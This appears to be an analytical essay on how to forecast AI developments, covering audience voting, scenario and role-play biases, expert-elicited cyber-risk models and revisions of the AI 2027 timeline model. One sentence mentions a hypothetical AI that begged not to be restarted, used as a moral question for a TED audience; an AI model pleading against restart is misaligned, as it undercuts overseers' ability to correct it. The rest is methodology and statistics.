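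An earlier debate, part of a podcast series, had a vaguer motion, "Don't Trust The Promises of Artificial Intelligence". Vice's *how to turn people cynical about artificial intelligence* reports an opening vote of 30% for, 41% against and 29% undecided, which included people watching online. Either side could have gained up to 29 percentage points from undecided voters alone.

### When is the majority right?

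The usual argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, that each voter has the same chance of being right, and that voters' errors are independent. If that chance is above 50%, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% in a group of 101. But when each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

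The theorem implies that when an audience shares a mistaken belief, enlarging it makes a wrong majority more likely. Most participants in the 2022 tournament gave AI little chance of winning Olympiad gold in mathematics by July 2025. If the organisers had held a vote, a clear majority would have chosen the wrong answer, and recruiting more people with the same belief would have made that outcome even more certain.

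Voters' independence matters as much as their competence. Suppose all 101 members of an audience have read the same news story. Half of such stories are sound and give each reader an 80% chance of being right, while the other half are misleading and give each reader a 40% chance. Each reader is right 60% of the time on average. The majority does worse, at about 51%, because it is almost always right after a sound story and almost always wrong after a misleading one.

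Forecasts also share a source of error that knowledge can't remove. If a treaty has a 60% chance of being signed, well-informed voters will all predict that it will be signed, and they will all be wrong 40% of the time, however many of them there are.

Asking for predictions instead of preferences helps when voters know something about the outcome. In *Forecasting Elections* (2011), David Rothschild and Justin Wolfers used American surveys that asked people both how they would vote and who they thought would win. Across 345 state-level results in presidential elections from 1952 to 2008, the two questions gave different winners 77 times, and the candidate people expected to win did so in 60 of those races. Rothschild and Wolfers estimate that people answered the question about who would win as if each had asked about twenty friends how they would vote.

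This is good evidence for asking about expectations, but friends are an unusually good source on elections because they are the ones voting. Friends could tell you something about whether workers will accept AI in their offices, but almost nothing about when a machine will be able to do original physics. Rothschild and Wolfers also got accurate forecasts from very unrepresentative groups of voters, after using past elections to learn how such groups' expectations differ from results. Organisers of AI debates have no comparable record.

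Sometimes a minority knows the right answer and also knows that it is a minority. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people for their own answer and for the share of others who will agree with it. They choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose a crowd is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% say yes, but on average people expect 75% to say yes. "No" gets 40% of the votes instead of the expected 25%, so the method chooses "no", which is correct. This happens because the people who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect others to choose Philadelphia, while those who choose Philadelphia don't realise that they are making a mistake. Across 490 questions, on topics such as state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21% fewer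 errors than a majority vote.

Those questions already had answers, but in 2018 Michael Lee, Irina Danileiko and Julie Vi tested the method on real forecasts by asking fans who called themselves extremely knowledgeable to predict the winners of 256 American football games. The method beat the fans' majority vote and the media experts, though the researchers called their results exploratory. For AI, it might help predict whether a company will release a model by June, if a few people in the room have heard about a delay and know that most others haven't. It is much less useful for predicting the state of the world in 2045.

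Discussion can also improve a large audience's answers. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, tested this on 5,180 people at a live event in Buenos Aires. Participants first worked alone on eight factual questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, agreed on answers to some of the questions and finally answered alone again. Averaging the agreed answers of just four groups, or 20 people, was more accurate than averaging the thousands of answers people first gave alone.

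The groups could often work out an answer. For example, they could estimate the number of goals in a World Cup by multiplying the number of matches by the typical number of goals per match. Some AI questions, such as what a training run costs, can be answered this way, but others can't. Mariano Sigman, one of Navajas's co-authors, and Dan Ariely later asked a TED audience to judge whether a researcher was right to restart an AI that had begged not to be restarted. Small groups can agree on that too, but no one can check whether agreeing made their answer more accurate.

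### How to get a forecast from a live audience

Before anyone speaks, the organiser should collect private probabilities for events that have a deadline and a stated source for the outcome. Several questions that resolve within a year are better than one about 2050. After the speeches, people can discuss the questions in groups of five and then enter a second private probability for each, as in the IDEA protocol. If each person uses the same anonymous code both times, the organiser can count how many people revised their forecasts and in which direction, which was not possible with the Munk vote.

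Voting apps often display a bar chart that grows as votes come in, so late voters may follow early ones, as in the herding models. The organiser should hide the totals until voting closes. Matrix games avoid the same problem when everyone reveals their cards together.

An audience vote should ask what people want separately from what they expect. The election surveys asked people who would win separately from how they intended to vote. An AI event could similarly ask "Do you want this treaty?" and then "Whatever you want, how likely is it?" If supporters give the treaty a 50% chance and opponents give it 20%, some of that gap may be wishful thinking, and readers should see both figures.

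The record should also include how many people attended, their occupations, whether they were in the room or online, and how many answered each time. People who buy tickets to a debate about AI are not a representative sample of the public. Because those who stay to the end may also differ from the rest of the audience, the organiser should measure revision only among people who answered both times.

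## Do scenarios and role-play make forecasts better or worse?

Experiments have found that scenarios can improve a forecast by bringing up possibilities the forecaster had neglected, or worsen it by making a vivid story seem more likely than it is. Role-play has a better record, but only at predicting what the parties to a particular conflict will decide, which is a much narrower task than assigning probabilities to a long chain of events.

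In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed how easily people neglect causes that nobody mentions. They gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each was to blame. When the diagram left out several major causes, people attributed far too few failures to the branch for "all other problems". Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. Someone forecasting AI progress who has never thought about electricity shortages may likewise underestimate the chance of delays, and a scenario about a shortage could correct that.

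But spelling out possibilities tends to raise estimates whether or not they were too low. In a 1994 experiment by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, students estimated that natural causes accounted for 58% of American deaths. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of over 90%. Judging unnatural causes separately raised the total from 32% to 53%, which was further from the true figure of under 10%.

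### When a story seems more likely than its ending

In July 1982 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. An invasion followed by a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension from any cause. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% in the group asked about both events and 0.14% in the group asked only about a suspension.

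In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred than to judge the chance of both. A suspension would have been fairly likely after an invasion, which raises the estimate for the two together. They found that adding a dramatic rise in oil prices to a 30% fall in American oil consumption raised estimates less, perhaps because anyone imagining such a fall already thinks of prices. In other problems, a cause raised estimates most when it was plausible but did not come to mind immediately, which is the kind of cause good scenario writers look for.

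The forecasters in Istanbul didn't necessarily contradict themselves, because each person saw only one version. If those who read about Poland thought an invasion had a 1% chance and would lead to a suspension 47% of the time, their answer of 0.47% would be coherent, and the other group would have made the mistake by not thinking of Poland. Neither event happened in 1983, but a single year is very little evidence about which of two probabilities below 1% was better.

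Other tests in the same article are harder to explain this way, because the same people judged both possibilities. In one, 103 physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms by probability. On average, 91% of them ranked the combination of a likely and an unlikely symptom as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that people often don't understand the word "probability" in its mathematical sense. That can't be the whole explanation either, because Tversky and Kahneman also had students bet on sequences of die rolls without mentioning probability. Of those playing for real money, 65% chose a sequence that contained a shorter one they could have bet on instead, even though the shorter one was more likely to come up.

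Rewording the question can reduce this error. In one study, 65% of respondents estimated that a higher percentage of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack than had had a heart attack at any age. When the researchers instead asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25% made this mistake. That share fell to 11% when respondents first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. The organiser of an AI workshop could ask people to imagine 100 possible futures and say how many contain a serious AI accident, how many contain a treaty, and how many contain both.

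Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they thought it highly misleading to use them as the main way to assess probabilities. One reason is that stories make an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seem more likely than one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure, even when the two are equally probable.

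### The effect of imagining an outcome

Picturing an outcome may be enough to make a forecaster think it more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment with 97 students before the American presidential election of 1976. Students asked to imagine Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did students asked to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Explaining the imagined result as well made no further difference, so working out reasons does not seem to have persuaded the students. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely when it is easier to imagine.

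Carter won, so the students who had been instructed to picture his victory looked better informed, but only because they happened to get those instructions. If he had lost, the same exercise would have made them less accurate than the other group.

The effect also depends on the question. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had recently won the championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' forecasts of the team's win-loss record did not differ. An organiser who measures the effect of an AI scenario with a single question could therefore miss it or overstate it.

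Repetition may strengthen the effect. Karl Szpunar and Daniel Schacter found in 2013 that people found events more plausible after imagining them repeatedly, at least when the events were emotional. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, the game about an AI race, became much more worried about war over 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also write that running the games made the uncertainty more visceral and left them swinging between optimism and pessimism. The facilitators may have learnt something about how races escalate, or repetition may have made war easier for them to picture.

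One stated purpose of their game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. A rise in players' estimates of those risks would serve this purpose but would not by itself show that the new estimates were more accurate.

Using several scenarios offers some protection against anchoring. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) argues that planners who rely on a single scenario are more likely to anchor on an initial estimate and never re-evaluate it. But Philip Tetlock's experiments show that considering many scenarios can create a different problem.

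### Tetlock's scenario exercises

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over many years. He classed some as hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big theory, and others as foxes, who draw on many ideas and are more willing to doubt themselves. The foxes were generally better forecasters. He also had experts work through scenarios about whether Canada would break up and about the future of the Japanese economy. Consultants sell such exercises as a cure for overconfidence, so one might have expected the exercises to help the hedgehogs most.

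Econlib (2006) reports that the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should when exactly one outcome must occur. Afterwards they rated every outcome as more likely, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average. They also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, so their forecasts became less accurate. Foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected, because they knew enough to fill in each story and were willing to take it seriously. Hedgehogs dismissed the stories that didn't fit their theories.

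Judgments about the past show a similar pattern. Tetlock and Lebow (2017, first printed in 2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, report that experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. Experts who thought through detailed ways in which the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 might have turned violent came to see violence as more likely. No one can check whether they were right to change their minds, whereas Canada's survival is at least some evidence against the experts who had come to expect its break-up.

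The simplest remedy for totals above 100% is to divide each probability by the total. Suppose an expert considers three futures for a country:

| | No change | One province leaves | The country breaks up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenarios | 70% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| After the scenarios | 72% | 50% | 36% | 158% |
| After division by the total | 45.6% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 100% |

When there are more than two possible outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them. If nothing changes in the country, the expert's score is 0.14 before the scenarios, 0.46 after them and 0.45 after the division. The division makes her probabilities consistent again but recovers almost none of the lost accuracy. It would restore her original forecast only if the scenarios had inflated every probability by the same factor. Here they inflated the unlikely outcomes by a much larger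 factor, because 70% has little room to rise.

The corrected forecast would still be an improvement if the expert had been too sure of the status quo. If one province leaves, the correction improves her score from 1.14 to 0.73. Assuming that a province leaving is twice as likely as a break-up, the corrected forecast has the better expected score whenever the real chance of no change is below about 58%. Forcing the total to 100% can therefore remove the contradiction, but whether it improves her forecast depends on how wrong she was originally. Organisers could instead show her the total and ask her to fix it herself, which would at least make her decide which stories she had overrated.

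### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment from the first year of the Good Judgment Project. Researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. The scenario training included warnings about the dangers of scenario thinking. Each course took about 45 minutes.

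Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also taught them to avoid predicting too much change or giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates where they could, and watch for overconfidence.

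People with scenario training were more accurate than those with no training, and people with probability training were more accurate still. Both differences were statistically significant. For questions that stayed open at least a month, the researchers also report scores by when people made their forecasts. The table gives simple averages across those who worked alone, those who saw the crowd's forecasts and those in teams. On this scale, always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.50.

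| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Almost all the benefit of scenario training came in the first week. This is probably because thinking of more possibilities helps most when there is little news, and becomes redundant once events have ruled most of them out. Probability training helped throughout. In the second year, the researchers kept probability training and dropped scenario training.

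The experiment had a control group and known outcomes, so it is good evidence that people can learn to use scenarios without becoming less accurate. But we can't separate the effect of imagining more futures from the effect of the warnings. The questions also stayed open for only about three months on average, and a short course on building scenarios is very different from reading a long, persuasive story such as *AI 2027*.

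### Wider ranges and checkable claims

Scenarios may also help by making forecasters less sure of themselves. Tom Savage and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that experts' ranges for the future cost and performance of technologies too often miss the actual value. In a pilot study, they gave some forecasters briefing notes on policy, economic and social factors that might affect a technology. These forecasters set wider ranges than those without the notes.

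Wider ranges are an improvement only if the narrower ones missed too often. A standard way to score a range that should contain the truth 80% of the time adds a penalty for missing:

score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the truth falls outside it

Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster expects an AI training run to cost between $20 million and $40 million, and a briefing on electricity prices and export controls leads her to widen the range to $10–90 million. If the cost is $30 million, her score rises from 20 to 80. If the cost is $60 million, her score falls from 220 to 80. If these are the only two possible costs, widening the range improves her expected score when the higher one has more than a 30% chance. Savage and colleagues showed that briefings change the width of forecasters' ranges, but they would have to compare the ranges with what the technologies eventually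 cost to show that briefings improve accuracy.

*Using scenarios to forecast outcomes of a refugee crisis* (2019), by Lars Wicke and colleagues, checked forecasts against events. The researchers trained 40 Turkish students in a brainstorming technique, and each student then wrote three to six scenarios for the six months after a Turkish ban on the entry of Syrian refugees. The researchers hadn't asked for forecasts, but the students' first scenarios contained up to 17 each, and on average 45% of these came true. Students who made more forecasts were no more or less accurate.

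The 45% figure is hard to judge because some claims are much safer than others. A student who writes that some refugees will try to cross the border illegally is much more likely to be right than one who writes that a particular government will fall. The study also had no group that made forecasts without writing scenarios first. It shows that scenarios can contain claims precise enough to check, which is useful, but it doesn't show that writing scenarios improved anyone's judgment.

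### Role-play and real conflicts

The strongest evidence for role-play comes from Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher. For *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), he wrote disguised descriptions of six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and the occupation of a museum by Dutch artists, and asked participants which of a few possible decisions the parties would reach. Twenty-one game theorists made 99 forecasts and were right 37% of the time, averaged across the conflicts. People using unaided judgment were right 28% of the time.

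Another 933 people took roles and acted out the conflicts in 158 sessions. Green counted the decision the players reached as the session's forecast. On average, 64% of the sessions ended with the decision the real parties had made.

Critics have questioned Green's choice of conflicts. Researchers tend to notice disputes with surprising endings, which unaided judges would predict badly even if their judgment was good. Green's unaided judges did little better than chance. This could be due to the selection, or it could mean that conflicts really are that hard to predict. In a 2005 study, he extended the comparison to eight conflicts. Role-play was right a little over 60% of the time, compared with around 30% for both game theorists and unaided judges, and 28% expected from guessing.

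Eight conflicts is a small sample, however many sessions Green ran, because sessions about the same conflict tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose role-play's success rate varies from one conflict to another with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The average over six conflicts would then have a standard error of about 10 points, even with hundreds of sessions on each. The gap between 64% and 28% would still be clear unless the selection of conflicts was biased. Role-play also takes more people. Green needed about six for each forecast, whereas a game theorist worked alone.

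In a 2011 study, Green and Scott Armstrong asked people to think carefully about how each party would see the conflict, without role-playing it. Naval postgraduate students were right 31% of the time and other students 33%, hardly better than guessing. When people played the roles with one another, about 60% of the outcomes matched the real ones. The advantage of role-play seems to come from the interaction, in which one party's offer or threat can draw a refusal or concession that no one person had foreseen.

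Someone writing an AI scenario who works out alone what the Chinese government would do next is using the method that barely beat guessing. Kokotajlo and his co-authors partly avoided this by drawing on tabletop exercises, but those relied on the players' ideas about governments they had mostly never worked for.

### Why the results differ

Role-play and scenario exercises produce forecasts in different ways. When Tetlock's experts considered the break-up of Canada, each had to turn a story into a probability, and how easily they could imagine the story could influence the number. In Green's sessions, the players tried to get what they wanted and Green recorded what they decided, so nobody had to judge how likely a story was. If seven out of ten runs of a session end in a settlement, the organiser can forecast a settlement with a probability of about 70%. The probabilities of the different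 outcomes add up to 100% because each run has exactly one outcome.

The players' own opinions lack this protection, because someone who has just spent four hours in a simulated crisis that ended in war may leave overestimating the chance of war. The number of sessions that end in war and the players' revised forecasts are therefore different kinds of evidence, and one could be reliable even if the other is not.

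The conflicts Green used were also unusually suitable for role-play. The parties and their interests were known, there were few possible decisions, and students could understand the stakes from a short description. Some questions about AI are similar, such as whether a company and a regulator will agree on conditions for releasing a new model. The question of who will control advanced AI in 2040 is different because it depends on technical progress that no negotiation can reveal, and on a long series of decisions. Once the players made a decision that the real parties will not make, they would be acting out a situation that will never arise.

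Little of this evidence comes from forecasts about AI. The published accounts of the three series of AI exercises don't give players' forecasts from before and after the exercises, so changes in those forecasts can't yet be compared with a control group or with later events. Gruetzemacher and colleagues called their article the first to report results from using this kind of game to anticipate AI futures, and the results it reports are what facilitators learnt. The superforecasters who filled in the tree of 16 AI scenarios gave higher probabilities of extinction afterwards, but there was no control group and the question can't resolve before 2100.

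Sarma and colleagues recommend AI scenarios so that officials plan for difficult futures instead of anchoring on comfortable ones that merely seem probable. This reason doesn't depend on accuracy. An official could prepare for a sudden jump in AI capabilities without changing her estimate of how likely it is. The experiments on imagination suggest that keeping the estimate unchanged will be difficult, so she should write it down before she reads the scenario.

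## How do expert judgments enter quantitative models, and does feedback improve the models?

A quantitative model combines several judgments into a forecast of something the experts may never have estimated directly, such as the yearly damage from cyberattacks. Modelers revise these models when experts change their answers, new data arrive or critics find mistakes. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the revised models forecast better than the originals.

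### From a question to a simulated result

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by the research group SaferAI, calculates risk by multiplying the frequency of an event by its chance of success and the harm it does. For cyberattacks, experts estimate the number of criminal groups, how many attempts each makes in a year, how often an attempt succeeds and how much damage a success causes. Each estimate becomes a parameter, a number the model needs as input.

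Suppose 20 groups make five attempts each and 10% of the attempts succeed:

20 × 5 × 0.10 = 10 successful attacks a year

If a discussion persuades the experts to raise their estimate of the success rate to 15%, the model gives 15 successful attacks. At $200,000 per attack, the yearly damage rises from $2 million to $3 million, even though their estimates of the number of groups and the cost of an attack stay the same.

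Experts give ranges as well as best guesses, and Monte Carlo simulation carries this uncertainty through to the forecast. Software fits a curve to each expert's answers, so that values near the best guess are likely and values near the limits are rare. It then draws a random value for each parameter, multiplies the values and records the result. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the forecast is.

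The ranges can change the forecast itself. For quantities without a natural upper limit, SaferAI uses a curve with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the number of groups is most likely 20 but could be anywhere from 10 to 60, its mean is 25. If the number of attempts is most likely 5 but could be anywhere from 2 to 14, its mean is 6. If the two quantities vary independently and the success rate is 10%, the average simulated result is 25 × 6 × 0.10, or 15 attacks. Adding the ranges raises the forecast as much as the revision to 15% did, even though the best guesses still multiply to 10.

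SaferAI draws all the parameters in each repetition from the same expert, because someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often. Suppose one expert estimates 40 groups and a 20% success rate, another estimates 10 groups and 5%, and both estimate five attempts per group. Their forecasts are 40 and 2.5 successful attacks, with a mean of about 21. If the software instead picked an expert at random for each parameter, about half of the repetitions would combine one expert's number of groups with the other's success rate and give 10 successful attacks, and the mean would fall to about 16.

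The simulated range covers only uncertainty about the parameters. Even if everyone knew that the success rate was exactly 10%, luck alone would typically produce anything from 4 to 16 successes in 100 attempts. SaferAI's method leaves out this variation, so its results don't show the range within which next year's damage will fall.

Errors that all the experts share are a bigger problem. Averaging partly cancels independent errors but not shared ones, and the same is true of repeating a tabletop exercise. If all the experts rely on a test that makes AI look more useful to attackers than it is, and this adds five percentage points to every answer, the average will be about five points too high, even after a million runs of the simulation. The simulated range won't reveal the error, because it reflects only the experts' stated doubts and their disagreements.

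### From benchmark tasks to the chance of an attack

The 2025 pilot study by Murray and colleagues produced a single parameter, the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating and deploying malicious software. The cybersecurity experts who took part had only minutes to discuss each question. The organisers told them to assume a 25% chance without AI, then showed them five tasks of rising difficulty from Cybench, a benchmark of security puzzles. For each task, the organisers asked the experts to suppose that it was the hardest one an AI system could solve. The fastest human team had needed seven minutes for the easiest task and five and a half hours for the hardest.

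The experts put the chance at 30–35% for the AI systems of early 2025, and at 40–65% for a system that could solve the whole benchmark. Murray and colleagues also publish the individual estimates from before and after each discussion, which make it possible to calculate how far the group moved on the first three tasks:

| Fastest human time for the task | Experts | Mean, first and revised | Median, first and revised |
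|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 7 | 35.1%, 27.7% | 28%, 28% |
| 42 minutes | 7 | 36.3%, 35.6% | 35%, 35% |
| 123 minutes | 5 | 36.0%, 35.4% | 30%, 32% |

The only large change is in the mean for the easiest task, and it comes mostly from one expert who lowered their estimate from 75% to 30%. Feedback would have seemed important in a model that used means, but a model that used medians would have given the same result before and after.

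The experts worked in two separate groups, and the averages make their estimates look more settled than they were. On the second task, the first group's answers ranged from 35% to 55% before the discussion and from 35% to 45% after it. The second group's range narrowed from 25–30% to 27–28%. But the gap between the groups' means shrank only slightly, from about 16 points to 14. The revised means were 41.5% and 27.7%, so a model based on the first group would have forecast one and a half times as many successful attacks as a model based on the second.

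The groups disagreed about what the benchmark measures. Members of the first group believed that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI system that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Members of the second group believed that real operations are messier than isolated puzzles and that few criminals know how to use such a system well. Neither group heard the other's argument. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports that two human panels differed by 16.6 points on average, while a panel of simulated experts came within 5.0 points of one of them.

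Some participants also said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty made them feel they should raise their estimate each time. Everyone saw the same order, so this could have created another shared error. Showing some experts the tasks in a different order would have helped measure it.

### Nine experts and fifty estimates

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine whole models that the same team went on to build, each for a different kind of attacker and target. Human experts supplied the estimates for only one model, in which a small criminal syndicate extorts money from small and medium-sized companies. Simulated experts supplied the estimates for the other eight.

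The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The model had ten parameters that AI might change, and the team asked about each at five levels of AI capability, so every expert had to make 50 estimates. The IDEA protocol requires four numbers per estimate, so each expert had to give 200 numbers in the first round and another 200 in the second, after an online discussion facilitated by superforecasters. SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment* puts the cost of this one scenario at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks.

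Murray and colleagues report the spread of the experts' estimates and how confident the experts were, but not how far the estimates moved between rounds. We therefore can't tell what the second round added beyond doubling the number of estimates.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. One expert's value for attackers with AI was only a third of the value the team had supplied for attackers without it. Another expert gave the same answer at all five levels of capability.

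The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's mean. An expert who knows that eight colleagues disagree with her has some reason to be less sure. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and the distance from the mean averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. A low correlation suggests that the experts didn't mean the same thing by their ranges, which the simulation treats as comparable. It doesn't prove that an expert was wrong, since the eight colleagues might have been.

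In seven of the nine scenarios, the models gave a higher expected loss when attackers used the best AI systems of late 2025 than when they used no AI. The expected loss was higher still with an AI system that could solve every benchmark task. Both human and simulated experts gave estimates for one scenario, and in some comparisons the human estimates produced an increase in expected loss more than ten times as large as the simulated ones did. Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

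A few extreme draws dominate the humans' result. The mean increase in risk was higher than three-quarters of the simulated values, which can happen if nine draws are between 1 and 3 and the tenth is 60. The report's comparison uses means, while the charts of yearly damage in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* use medians. With results this skewed, an official who sees only the means could form a very different idea of the danger from one who sees only the medians.

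In the other two scenarios, the expected loss fell when attackers gained access to AI. The team traces this partly to the simulated experts' view that current tools would hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the team had used for attackers without AI. With a best guess of 20, narrowing the range from 10–60 to 10–30 lowers the mean from 25 to 20 under the formula above. So part of the apparent benefit of AI to defenders came from how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty.

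Some judgments enter the model without being elicited from experts. To represent the AI systems of 2025, the team had to decide the hardest task those systems could solve. On one benchmark, the best system had solved five tasks, which ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. The team added these ranks, which gives 113, and noted that the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105. It therefore treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although the system had solved only two of those and three much harder ones. The team acknowledges that this method is imperfect. Another reasonable rule would have produced a different risk estimate from the same expert answers.

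### Breaking up the question or asking it directly

One commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubted that multiplying parameters together helps, and expected cybersecurity experts to forecast damage better if someone described an AI system in detail and asked them directly how much damage it would cause. The commenter also pointed out that the parameters affect one another. If a type of attack becomes very profitable, far more people will attempt it, but the model treats the number of attempts and the profit as independent.

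SaferAI accepts that independence is a limiting assumption. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, it replies that modelling the connections would require experts to estimate even more parameters. It also worries that experts who answer one broad question would each imagine a different scenario, since they already disagree about what very narrow ones mean. The pilot study supports that worry, because its experts asked what defences the target had and how long the attackers had to succeed.

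*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked experts directly for the chance of at least one attack in 2026 by a self-spreading program that would cause $10 billion or more in damage. The median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that a particular AI capability was widely available. Median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the conditional forecasts can be scored only if the capability becomes widely available.

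Organisers could compare the two approaches by randomly assigning some experts to estimate the parts and others to estimate the total, then checking which forecasts came closer to the recorded damage. Even if the direct estimates of the total were more accurate, the estimates of the parts would still show where the experts disagreed. SaferAI makes this argument from the history of nuclear safety. The first large probabilistic study of American reactors, in 1975, drew severe criticism, and the regulator partly rejected it in 1979. But the study had identified seemingly minor events as major contributors to the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, followed that pattern.

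### A timeline model and its revisions

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its model several times, which makes it a good case for studying feedback over time. The first version came out with *AI 2027* in April 2025. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used it to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do the programming in AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best human engineers.

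One of their methods extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete. The forecasters had to judge how fast the horizon was doubling, whether the doubling would speed up, and how long the horizon would have to be for an AI to count as a superhuman coder. Their other method estimated when AI systems would reach a top score on the research benchmark RE-Bench, then added time for each gap between the benchmark and real work, such as much larger bodies of code. No experiment had measured how long those gaps would take to close, so the forecasters estimated the times.

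A simplified calculation shows how much depended on these judgments. If a 15-minute horizon doubles every 4.5 months, it takes about 16 doublings, or six years, to reach ten working years (20,000 hours). If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes about three years. Lifland and Jurkovic gave steady and accelerating growth roughly equal weight.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the accelerating curve had little evidence behind it, fitted METR's past measurements poorly, and made the starting point almost irrelevant. In the example above, starting from a horizon of 1.5 minutes instead of 15 would delay the result by 15 months under steady growth but by less than three months under accelerating growth. The accelerating horizon also becomes infinite after 45 months, because the times for all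 future doublings add up to 4.5 ÷ 0.1.

Lifland accepted some of the errors titotal had found but defended the acceleration. He argued that moving from one-year to two-year tasks should require fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. An AI system that matched people on tasks of every length would also have no finite horizon, so the curve must eventually bend upwards if such a system is ever to exist. This is a reasonable argument for eventual acceleration, but it doesn't show that the acceleration had begun by 2025 or that 10% is the right rate.

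The project replaced the model in December 2025. The new version's forecast for the full automation of coding was about three years later than the old one's. The project said this was mainly because it now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before full automation. The forecast therefore changed mostly because the project revised its opinion about an input and how to model it, not because of three years of disappointing results.

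The project then compared its 2025 predictions with events, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but measured quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had AI agents scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The best published score was then about 75%, and it reached only about 81% by the end of the year.

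These grades are useful because the predictions had dates and the project published an unflattering result about its own predictions. But the forecasters chose which quantities to include and graded the predictions themselves, and an average pace depends on how much weight each quantity gets. The scenario also described the year its writers thought most likely, which was earlier than their medians, so progress slower than in the scenario doesn't by itself mean that their medians were too early.

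In April 2026 the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and it moved Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. By their definition, an automated coder exists when a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The reasons they gave included a new version of METR's measurements, results for newly tested AI systems, and shorter estimates of the horizon's doubling time. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5.

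The revisions since the first version were of different kinds:

| Date | Change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Lifland accepts errors that a critic found | Correcting an error |
| December 2025 | Smaller speed-up of research before full automation, in a new model | Changing an opinion |
| April 2026 | METR's new version and results for more AI systems | Adding data |
| April 2026 | Shorter doubling time | Changing an opinion in response to data |

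The last two are easy to confuse. METR's results are measurements, but the forecasters had to decide whether to give the most recent ones more weight than the longer trend. That decision can matter as much as the data. If ten doublings remain, reducing the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 makes the forecast date 15 months earlier.

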